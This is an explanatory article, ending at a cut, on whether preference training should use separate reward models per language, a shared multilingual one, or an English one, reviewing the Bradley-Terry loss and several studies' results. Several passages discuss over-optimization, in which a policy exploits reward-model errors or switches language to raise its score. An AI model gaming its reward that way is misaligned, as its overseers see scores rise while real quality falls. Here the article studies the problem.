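# Separate reward models for each language or one multilingual reward model in preference training

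## What a reward model does and how it can cover several languages

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers use these scores in preference training, the stage that adjusts an already capable language model towards answers people prefer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

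Most preference data and most experiments are in English. A developer whose users also write in German, Turkish or Swahili has to decide how to score responses in those languages. The options are a separate reward model for each language, one reward model trained on all the languages together, or an English reward model used for every language.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern for preference training. It describes InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI derived from GPT-3. Human labelers first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The labelers then ranked answers produced by models, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model further with reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original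 GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

The second stage uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. To train a reward model on these pairs, a developer takes a base model (a pretrained language model), adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the weights until the better answers tend to score higher. According to Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually start with a model that has already had some training in following instructions.

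What happens next depends on how the developer wants to use the scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, write the quantity to maximize as the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

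over prompts $x$ and the policy's own answers $y$. Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting model, and $\beta$ sets its size.

In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This method doesn't change any weights.

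Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so a developer who already has labelled pairs needs no reward model. But the labels often come from a reward model. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, scored the answers with a reward model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair for DPO. Any errors the reward model makes in a language carry over into those pairs.

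### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual way to fit a reward model goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

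$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the better answer scores 2.3 and the worse one 1.3. The difference is 1, the predicted probability that the better answer is preferred is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If both answers scored the same, the prediction would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the prediction would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training corrects the model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. (Hong and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign and the logarithm. Minimizing it in that form would lower the better answer's score.) DPO uses the same loss, with $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$ in place of the score.

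The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 give the same loss as 2.3 and 1.3, and Lambert points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This matters little in one language but can become a problem with several. The two answers in a pair are normally in the same language, so nothing in the loss stops a reward model from scoring every Turkish answer two points above an equally good English one.

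### Four arrangements for four languages

A developer might have 40,000 preference pairs in English, 10,000 in German, 3,000 in Turkish and 300 in Swahili. These numbers are invented, but real collections are also lopsided.

| Arrangement | Pairs that go in | What scores a Turkish answer |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model per language | Each language's own pairs, into four separate models | The Turkish reward model, trained on 3,000 pairs |
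| One per language family | English and German together (50,000); Turkish alone; Swahili alone | The Turkic reward model, which here has the same 3,000 pairs |
| English only | 40,000 English pairs | The English reward model, unchanged |
| Shared multilingual | All 53,300 pairs | The shared reward model; under 6% of its pairs were Turkish |

If each language has its own reward model, data from other languages cannot affect the Turkish scores, but the Swahili model has only 300 preference pairs to train on. Training one model per language family helps only languages whose relatives have data. German gains 40,000 English pairs, but Turkish gains nothing unless the developer finds some Azerbaijani or Kazakh pairs, and Swahili would need pairs from another Bantu language such as Zulu.

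In the English-only arrangement, the reward model has no Turkish preferences to learn from, but its base model was pretrained on Turkish text if the developer chose a multilingual one. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) state the assumption behind this arrangement in *Reuse Your Rewards*: a good English answer is still good when translated into Spanish, so a model that can score quality in one language should be able to do so in another that it also represents well. They consider this a mild assumption, though less safe where the answer depends on culture.

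When languages share one reward model, training on one language can affect results in another. This is called positive transfer when results improve, as when German preference pairs make the Turkish scores more accurate. It is called negative interference when results get worse, as when the English pairs, which are far more numerous, shift the model's weights in a way that makes the Turkish scores less accurate. Which effect is stronger has to be tested, and the answer may differ between Turkish and Swahili.

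The answer probably depends largely on resource level, meaning how much text and labelled data exist in a language. English ranks highest, and Swahili is far lower. Researchers often estimate resource level with a proxy. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) uses a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. However, languages with more text do not always have more preference labels. In a public set of about 140,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, English accounts for 52%, according to *mR3* (2025). Polish is second with 10%, ahead of Russian and Chinese, which both have more text on the web.

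### The policy has training languages too

"English-only preference training" can mean that the reward model was trained on English preference pairs, or that the policy was trained only on English prompts. Papers usually vary only one of these, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about the other.

Wu and colleagues call the reward model's language the source and the policy's language the target, so using an English reward model to train a Spanish policy is a transfer from English to Spanish. Hong and colleagues also vary the reward model. Their policy always trains in the target language, on pairs labelled by either an English or a target-language reward model. By contrast, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, use a single reward model throughout their work on Cohere's Aya and vary the number of languages the policy trains in, from one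 to five to 23. Their experiment can show whether a policy benefits from training in more languages, but not whether separate reward models would have done better than the one they used.

The developer with four languages could train the policy on Turkish prompts using an English reward model. The policy would then get feedback on its Turkish answers, but from a reward model trained without any Turkish preferences. Or the developer could use the shared reward model, whose training data includes the 3,000 Turkish pairs, but train the policy only on English prompts. The reward model would then never score a Turkish answer during policy training.

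### Why most non-English preference pairs are translations

Text in a new language is easier to find than preference labels, which require somebody to read two answers and choose the better one. Wu and colleagues note that a developer should ideally collect new labels from time to time as the policy changes, which repeats the labeling cost for every language. Dang and colleagues write that many languages have almost no high-quality preference data, and that efforts to generate it with language models have mostly focused on English.

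Existing multilingual preference datasets are small. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) combined the training portions of HelpSteer3 and CARE, two collections labelled by native speakers, and got 4,885 examples across 14 languages, or about 350 per language. *CAPO* (2025) cites four earlier projects that had built multilingual preference datasets and reports that none had released its data. It instead used machine translations that people had corrected, treating the corrected version as the better answer and the raw output as the worse, and got 800 training pairs.

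Machine translation is much cheaper than collecting human preferences in each language. Hong and colleagues assembled 86,000 English pairs and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, which added 344,000 pairs without any new human choices. Translation also keeps the content the same in every language, so differences between reward models are less likely to come from differences in the prompts.

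Translating preference data introduces translationese, the unnatural wording of translated text. Dang and colleagues suspect that translationese held back earlier multilingual preference training, along with the lack of variety that comes from translating the same pairs repeatedly. If both answers in a Turkish pair came from the same translation system, a reward model can learn little from them about what a Turkish reader would find natural, even though the policy will write Turkish directly. The label also comes from a comparison of the English texts, so it can be wrong for the Turkish pair if the better answer was badly translated.

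A "Turkish reward model" in a research paper may well be trained on English preference data translated into Turkish. There are exceptions, such as the summarization experiments by Wu and colleagues, who had human ratings of summaries in all six of their languages.

### Accuracy on pairs and the quality of the policy

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The test doesn't require training a policy, and it is easy to repeat in many languages once the pairs exist. But users interact with the policy, which is usually measured by its win rate, or how often a judge (a person or a strong language model) prefers its answer to another model's. If the judge can declare ties, a win rate below 50% does not necessarily mean that the model is worse.

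A reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the performance of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) ran experiments on relevance, factuality and completeness, and found that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not the most accurate ones. Those reward models were built on Longformer, an older and smaller kind of network, so the result may not carry over to current reward models.

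Reward model accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality in a multilingual summarization study. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages twice, once by the reward model's accuracy in the target language and once by the win rate of the resulting policy. The average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate in Vietnamese as always guessing the more common label, but it still improved policies in other languages.

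One reason for the mismatch is over-optimization. A reward model only approximates human preference, and a policy optimized hard enough against it exploits its errors, so the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Lambert reproduces an example from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against the first model and checked it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer appeared in the second's. Testing a reward model on a fixed set of pairs can miss this problem, because the policy ends up writing answers unlike any in the set.

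Another reason is the size of the gaps between scores. Accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the better answer scores higher by five points or by a hundredth of a point, but if all the policy's answers score nearly the same, reinforcement learning has little signal to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measured how widely each reward model's scores spread over the policy's own answers, as well as its accuracy on both those answers and answers from an existing dataset. The difference between the two sets of answers probably matters more outside English, where the dataset's answers are often translations and the policy's are not.

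The Bradley-Terry loss also does not determine how scores in one language compare with scores in another. Zhou and colleagues used four reward models to score the same content in 23 languages, taken from M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark of preference pairs, and its English original. Scores were higher in languages with less web text (a rank correlation of −0.81). One of the four models, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, reached 93% accuracy on the English safety pairs and 87% on the Ukrainian ones. Under a single cutoff for all languages, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. On the question of why free speech leads to hate speech, a poor answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although the better answer still scored higher in both languages.

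The harm from such an offset depends on how the scores are used. In best-of-n, it does no harm if all n answers are in one language, because their scores shift together. The same holds for reinforcement learning. The offset can do harm when the policy can increase its score by switching language, a risk that Zhou and colleagues raise but did not test in training. It can also do harm when a developer compares scores across prompts. Lambert describes rejection sampling, in which the developer fine-tunes the policy on its own best-scoring answers. One variant takes the top scorers from the whole pool instead of the best answer to each prompt, so the offset would fill the training set with answers in lower-resource languages, regardless of quality.

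## Training a separate reward model for each language

In *Okapi*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran preference training separately in 26 languages, from Russian and German to Telugu and Kannada, with a separate fine-tuned model, reward model and policy for each. They report that nobody had previously used reinforcement learning in this way for open models in several languages.

### Okapi's pipeline

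Lai and colleagues started with the 52,000 English instructions in Alpaca, a Stanford dataset that an OpenAI model had generated from a small set of human-written examples, and generated 106,000 more by the same method. ChatGPT then translated all 158,000 instructions and their answers into each of the 26 languages. Other projects had translated only the instructions and let ChatGPT answer in the target language. Lai and colleagues expected ChatGPT to make more errors outside English, so they used it in other languages only to translate.

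For each language, training then went as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a base model to imitate the answers in the 52,000 translated Alpaca examples. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each of 42,000 further instructions. ChatGPT translated the instruction and the answers back into English, then ranked the four from best to worst, with no ties.
3. They trained a copy of the fine-tuned model on pairs from these rankings, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This was the language's reward model.
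4. They trained the policy on the remaining 64,000 instructions with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Only the top four layers of the network changed.

In the ranking step, Lai and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge correctness, coherence and naturalness from English translations of the answers. A clumsy Telugu answer can be translated into smooth English, so Okapi's Telugu reward model could learn which answers had better content, but probably not much about good Telugu.

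### What reinforcement learning added

For comparison, Lai and colleagues fine-tuned another model in each language on all 158,000 examples, without a reward model. The base models were BLOOM for all 26 languages and LLaMA for the 14 it supports, each with seven billion parameters. They tested the models on ChatGPT translations of three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (everyday inference), and MMLU (academic and professional knowledge).

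| Base model and test | Base model, % correct | Supervised fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, ARC | 28.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| BLOOM, HellaSwag | 36.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| BLOOM, MMLU | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| LLaMA, ARC | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA, HellaSwag | 46.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA, MMLU | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning in every row, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. The gains were smallest in the seven lowest-resource languages, where BLOOM improved by 0.9 points on ARC and 1.1 on HellaSwag but did not improve on MMLU. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, and BLOOM's averages for those languages on ARC and MMLU were about 26% even after reinforcement learning, so the models may have been too weak for the tests to detect much improvement. Multiple-choice questions are also an odd test of preference training,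 which is supposed to improve the answers a model writes.

Multilingual models with no preference training soon outperformed Okapi's models, Dang and colleagues note. These included Aya 23, which they used as their own starting point. They suspect that Okapi's translated data was to blame. In the preference data, only the prompts were translated. Okapi's models generated the ranked answers, after training on translated text. Aya 23 also had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference data. It also doesn't show that using separate reward models was the problem, because Lai and colleagues never trained a shared reward model on the same rankings.

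### Reward models built on native preferences

Okapi's reward models learned from ChatGPT's rankings, with no human judgments. In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese reward model using both human and GPT-4o judgments. Most of the prompts were real queries from Chinese users, and each had about five answers from models such as Qwen, Llama and GPT-4. Human annotators ranked the answers to 3,260 prompts, which gave 37,618 comparisons. GPT-4o supplied another 332,370, and a reward model trained on the human comparisons filtered out GPT-4o labels that contradicted each other.

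Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on existing preference datasets, starting each from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They tested them all on a separate set of Chinese prompts with human rankings. The table gives accuracy on prompts from public datasets and on instructions from real users.

| Training data | Public prompts | User instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Huozi, the best earlier Chinese dataset | 72.8% | 68.2% |
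| UltraFeedback, the best English dataset | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| Cheems, GPT-4o labels only, unfiltered | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Cheems, human labels only | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Cheems, human and filtered GPT-4o labels | 85.7% | 83.2% |

Training on the human labels alone produced a far better reward model than training on almost nine times as many unfiltered GPT-4o labels. The best general reward model in the test, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached about 75% on both sets of prompts. It is smaller than the Cheems model, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia did no better. The Cheems model also scored 92% on RewardBench, the standard English benchmark, compared with 94% for the Skywork model, so it lost little accuracy in English by learning from Chinese preferences.

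A dataset was not useful just because it was in Chinese. UltraFeedback beat every earlier Chinese dataset, and HH-RLHF, an English dataset from Anthropic, gave better results in English (75% and 74%) than in its Chinese version (70% and 65%). Hong and colleagues also found that English reward models did better than target-language models trained on translations.

Some of the Cheems model's lead probably comes from how Wen and colleagues built the test. The human labels in the training and test data came from the same annotation protocol, and many of the same models wrote the answers in both. The general reward models had not been trained on labels made under that protocol. The experiment is good evidence for using native human labels, but it provides almost no evidence on whether to train a separate model on them, because Wen and colleagues did not try training a shared multilingual reward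 model on the same Chinese labels.

Few languages have data like this. For *IndoPref*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 4,099 Indonesian preference pairs, with prompts and judgments from native speakers, but used them to test existing models. The best dedicated reward models agreed with the annotators on about 72% of pairs, which suggests that one trained for Indonesian could do better. But the collection has only 522 prompts, which is small for training.

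Other developers have used cheaper substitutes for native labels. Preferred Networks' *Building a strong Japanese reward model on PLaMo* describes a model trained mainly on English preference data, because good Japanese data was scarce and the licenses of several strong open datasets ruled out commercial use. The model still outperformed every open reward model that Preferred Networks tested. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes 98,744 preference pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, but Google's Gemini Flash chose the better answers and 70% of the prompts were translations. The developers did not use this reward-model work in the model they released.

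### The case for keeping languages apart

The most intuitive argument for separate reward models is that people who speak different languages may want different answers. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a Polish preference dataset of 57,374 pairs. A team of 33 annotators wrote most of the prompts, including questions about Polish history, politics and government services, because the project wanted its models to follow Polish norms. The project also translated English preference data, but kept only about 5% of the translated examples after human checks. Local norms can include official ones. The Chinese annotators in Cheems worked under guidelines that favored answers adhering to "core socialist values". A developer who pools Chinese and English labels has to decide whether that preference should affect English scores. Training separate reward models avoids this decision because the Chinese labels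 don't affect the English model.

But preference labels from native speakers do not guarantee that a model's writing will sound native. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reports that preference training made some of the models' Polish worse, because the preferred answers often came from models trained mostly on English. Annotators can only choose among the answers they are given unless they write a better one, as the Polish annotators sometimes did.

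A second argument for separate reward models is that languages in a shared model compete for its capacity, which can cause negative interference. Separate models avoid this, but it isn't clear how often interference is a problem. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) compares policies trained on English preference pairs, Arabic pairs or both. Pooling the two helped Llama and Jais, an Arabic-English model. Llama's score in English rose from 3.53 with English data alone to 3.78 with both. Pooling slightly hurt Qwen, but Qwen did best in both languages after training on English alone, which doesn't support training a separate Arabic model. These results are for policies, and reward models may behave differently.

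Separate reward models are also easier to update. If new Turkish labels arrive, the developer can retrain the Turkish model without changing the German scores. Retraining a shared model changes every language's scores a little, so the developer has to retest every language.

The languages that would benefit most from a separate reward model often have the least data to train one. *Relic* (2025) found that open multilingual reward models could not reliably tell safe answers from unsafe ones in low-resource Indian languages such as Bodo. There are not enough Bodo preference pairs to train a separate reward model, which would otherwise be an obvious fix.

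### When separate reward models train one policy

In Okapi, each policy learned from only one reward model. Most developers, however, want a single policy for all their users. With separate reward models, the German one would score that policy's German answers and the Turkish one would score its Turkish answers. Training the two reward models separately does nothing to make their scores comparable.

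The objective that reinforcement learning maximizes shows why this matters. For any prompt, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ is again the size of the drift penalty. Dividing this expression for one answer by the same expression for another removes $Z(x)$:

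$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

So training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the gap between their scores and on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, suppose the German and Turkish reward models score equivalent pairs of answers like this:

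| Reward model | Better answer | Worse answer | Gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| German, with 10 added to every score | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Turkish, with scores four times as wide | 2 | 0 | 2 | 55 |

If the two answers in each language start out equally likely, the better one ends up with 73% of their combined probability in German and 98% in Turkish. Adding a constant to every score makes no difference, because it cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying every Turkish score by four has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by four for Turkish only, so the policy moves much further from its starting point in Turkish than in German. A smaller $\beta$ makes the mismatch worse. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Okapi used, even the German gap of 0.5 would multiply the better answer's odds by about 22,000 if training reached the optimum.

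A wider spread of scores is sometimes justified. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 between two answers predicts that 62% of people prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. If Turkish speakers really do agree more often, the stronger push is right. But the spread also depends on training. Noisy labels narrow it, because a model trained on contradictory choices learns to keep its scores close together. A large network can also learn to rank all 300 Swahili pairs correctly, and after that it can keep lowering the loss just by widening the gaps. Training could then push the policy hardest in Swahili, where the reward model is least reliable and over-optimization is most likely.

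The formula treats each prompt separately, but in practice all the languages share the policy's weights. Larger score gaps generally produce larger updates, so the language with the widest gaps would also have more influence on those weights. A constant added to one language's scores can cause some trouble too, depending on the algorithm. The one that Dang and colleagues favored compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, which removes the constant exactly. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected score, so the constant drops out only once that estimate matches each language's average.

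This argument is purely mathematical. Okapi could not test it, and a developer would have to measure how far the scales really differ. The usual remedy would be to normalize the scores per language. The developer samples several answers to each of a few hundred prompts in every language, measures how widely each reward model's scores vary among answers to the same prompt, and divides that model's scores by this spread. Subtracting each language's average score also removes constant offsets. But if the German answers really are almost equally good, normalization magnifies differences that don't matter. The developer would also need to repeat the measurement after retraining a reward model, so the models could be updated a little less independently.

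When training the Cheems reward model, Wen and colleagues added a penalty on the square of each score. This pulls scores towards zero, which limits both the constant added to a model's scores and their spread. Using the same penalty for every language would keep scores from growing without limit, but it wouldn't make their spread equal across languages.

### Choosing a reward model for each prompt

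Using separate reward models requires a way to choose which one scores each answer. The choice is easy for a long Turkish question but hard for a short message in Serbian or Croatian, which are similar enough to confuse a language detector. Okapi had separate models for these two languages. Many prompts also involve more than one language. For example, a Turkish user may ask for an email in German or mix English technical terms into a Turkish question.

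Translation requests are a particular problem because the reward model has to understand both languages. They were the hardest category for most of the models that Wiyono and colleagues tested. R3 14B, the most accurate reward model overall, got 50% of the translation pairs right, no better than guessing. A reward model trained only on Indonesian preferences would still depend on its base model to understand the other language.

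The developer can choose the reward model by the language of the prompt or of the answer. If the choice depends on the prompt, the Turkish reward model scores every answer to a Turkish question, and any constant offset in its scores still cancels when those answers are compared. But if the policy replies in English, the Turkish model has to score a kind of answer that may not have been in its training data. If the choice depends on the answer, different reward models can score two answers to the same question, which brings back the risk that the policy raises its score by switching language.

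## Using an English reward model for other languages

A developer with an English reward model can use it to score Turkish answers right away. A Turkish reward model needs Turkish preference pairs, its own training run and its own tests, so it is worth building only if it does better in Turkish than the English one. Policies trained with Okapi's 26 reward models beat supervised fine-tuning on most tests, but this doesn't show that the separate reward models were worth building. Lai and colleagues did not try using one English reward model for all the languages, which might have done as well with much less work.

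The English reward model is a serious competitor, because it usually has the most preference data behind it.

### Summaries in six languages

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in each of several languages and used each one to improve policies in all of them. For their main task, summarization, they used the Seahorse dataset, which has human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Its training data has about 14,000 ratings in English and 7,700 to 8,700 in each of the other languages. Each rating marks a single summary as good or bad, so they trained the reward models as ordinary classifiers, without the Bradley-Terry loss. The base model was mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters. They first gave each policy supervised fine-tuning on summaries in its own language.

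The table gives win rates for a fine-tuned model using best-of-n with n = 64 against the same model without best-of-n. PaLM-2-L, a much larger Google model, judged the responses. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The last column gives results for reward models trained on the English ratings machine-translated into the target language.

| Policy's language | Reward model trained in that language | English reward model | Trained on translated English ratings |
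|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 63.3% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 53.1% |

The English reward model beat the language-specific one in all five languages, by 3.7 to 7.1 points. It was also ahead in all five with GPT-4 as judge, though by only 0.4 points in Turkish. Over all 30 pairs of different languages, using a reward model unchanged gave a higher average win rate than translating its training data, 58.8% against 57.5%. The gap was wider with English as the source, at 64.7% against 58.7%.

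With reinforcement learning, most of the English reward model's advantage disappeared. When GPT-4 was the judge, the English reward model averaged 58.4% across the five languages and the language-specific ones averaged 58.5%. When PaLM-2-L was the judge, the English one was still ahead in Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, but by at most 3 points. The best source language also changed. In GPT-4's evaluations, the Vietnamese reward model was in the bottom half for every target language under best-of-n, but under reinforcement learning it was the best of the six for every language except Vietnamese.

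Human judges compared answers in English and Spanish only. Their Spanish results, which include a dialogue task, are less favorable to the English reward model than PaLM-2-L's:

| Task in Spanish | Spanish reward model | English reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 62.7% | 65.9% |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | 56.4% | 52.0% |

Each best-of-n figure is based on 100 comparisons and each reinforcement learning figure on 250, so the margins of error are roughly 10 and 6 points. The human results are too imprecise to show a difference between the two reward models on any of these tasks, but they do show that the English one improved Spanish summaries.

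For the dialogue task, Wu and colleagues used a small Google model, PaLM-2-XXS, and OpenAssistant, a collection of chat transcripts with human preference labels in English (22,000 pairs), Spanish (13,700) and Russian (2,600). Reinforcement learning worked poorly on this data, so they relied on best-of-n. When a Spanish reward model chose English answers, people preferred the results in 71.4% of cases, which is the basis for the headline claim that people preferred cross-lingually trained models more than 70% of the time. When the English reward model chose Spanish answers, the figure was 52.0%, which is no detectable improvement.

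PaLM-2-L rated the English reward model higher than the Spanish one in Spanish dialogue, at 65.0% against 62.4%. Model judges agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another, around 60 to 70% of the time. That is good enough for averages over thousands of answers, but the judges could still share a bias that people do not have.

### Why a reward model from another language might do better

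Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy is less able to exploit a reward model trained on another language. Suppose the summaries that Turkish raters liked happened to contain a certain stock phrase. A Turkish reward model could learn to reward the phrase, and a Turkish policy could raise its score by using it everywhere. An English reward model will have its own quirks, but if they concern English words, a policy writing in Turkish has little chance to exploit them.

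This would not protect against quirks unrelated to wording, such as a preference for longer answers, which can carry over into any language. The dialogue reward models' choices matched those of a simple rule based on answer length on 73% of test pairs, while their accuracy alone would predict about 57%.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. In one test, Wu and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict a reward model's score from the words in a summary, ignoring their order. The regression explained most of the variation in scores in both cases, with an R-squared of 0.65 when reward models scored their own language and 0.63 when they scored another. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is tiny.

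Wu and colleagues also point out that foreign reward models lost most of their advantage when the target-language reward model was the judge, as would happen if that judge shared the quirks. But best-of-n with a Turkish reward model picks the answer that model scores highest, so the same model would favor its own choices as a judge whether or not they exploited anything. The poor results from translated ratings are a third piece of evidence, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad translation could explain them.

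If policies were exploiting same-language reward models, one would also expect quality to fall as a policy drifted further from its starting point. But the researchers found no clear relationship between drift and win rate, and concluded that they had not observed over-optimization. Some policies may not have drifted far enough to show it. The Russian ones barely changed under reinforcement learning, whichever reward model they used.

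The English result may simply reflect the amount of data, since English had at least 60% more ratings than any other language. Wu and colleagues note that the ranking of source languages does not follow the amount of data, and suggest that English may have had more or better annotators. With only six languages, it is hard to rule out either explanation.

### Choosing a source language

Choosing reward models by their accuracy would have been a mistake. On held-out ratings in the other five languages, the English reward model averaged 67% accuracy and the language-specific ones averaged 71%. The English model was less accurate in every language except Russian, but it produced better policies under best-of-n.

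Linguistic similarity did not predict how well transfer worked either. Wu and colleagues took 123 features, such as word order and sound systems, from a database of the world's languages and tested whether transfer worked better between languages that share a feature. Four features passed the usual 5% significance threshold, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Vietnamese was the best source language for English under reinforcement learning, although the two languages are unrelated. The languages' shares of mT5's pretraining text did not predict the ranking.

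At least for best-of-n, a source language that worked well for one target language usually worked well for others, and English ranked near the top for all of them. But with the Russian and Vietnamese reward models, win rates in German and English fell below 50%, so best-of-n did worse in those cases than taking the policy's first answer.

A developer who uses an English reward model for another language still needs good fine-tuning data in that language. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Turkish policy on translated English summaries instead of Turkish ones, its win rate fell from 67% to 47% under best-of-n, which can only choose among answers the policy already writes. Part of the loss came from differences in the kind of text, since the English and Turkish datasets draw on different sources. With reinforcement learning, however, the Turkish win rate rose from 55% to 60%.

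### English preferences against translated ones

Hong and colleagues compared reward models more directly, using the same preference pairs in every language. They trained English reward models on 86,000 English pairs, and Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese ones on machine translations of those pairs. More than half of the pairs came from a synthetic set labelled by ArmoRM, an existing English reward model. The base models were the three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, both multilingual. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, translated into the four languages.

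| Test language | Llama: target-language | Llama: English | Qwen: target-language | Qwen: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English reward models were more accurate in every language tested, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. They were still much less accurate in these languages than in English, where the Llama reward model scored 90.0%.

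These averages cover four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Much of the English reward models' lead comes from reasoning, which in RewardBench means mathematics and code. In Chinese, they lead on reasoning by 26.7 points with Llama and 16.9 with Qwen. Without reasoning, their lead in Spanish, Italian and Korean shrinks to between 1.4 and 4.9 points, and in Chinese the target-language models lead by 2 to 3 points.

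The reason is ordinary chat, where the English reward models did very badly in Chinese:

| Chinese chat pairs | Chinese reward model | English reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 68.7% | 54.7% | −14.0 |
| Qwen | 69.8% | 58.7% | −11.1 |

With Llama, the English reward model was barely better than guessing. The Spanish, Italian and Korean reward models all beat it on the Chinese chat pairs, although they had no Chinese preference data either, so the lack of Chinese data does not fully explain the English model's poor result. Training on machine-translated text of any kind may help a reward model judge other machine-translated text, but nobody has tested this.

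The overall English lead also shrank in a larger model. With the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the English reward model was 0.9 points behind the target-language one in Spanish and between 0.6 and 1.1 points ahead in the other three languages. On Chinese chat it was still less accurate, at 55.0% against 67.9% for the Chinese reward model. The Spanish reward model had the highest average accuracy across the four languages, 77.0% against 76.0% for the English one, even though it was trained on translations. These results give little support to Hong and colleagues' claim that English is a lingua franca for reward modeling.

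### Measuring what training does to a multilingual model

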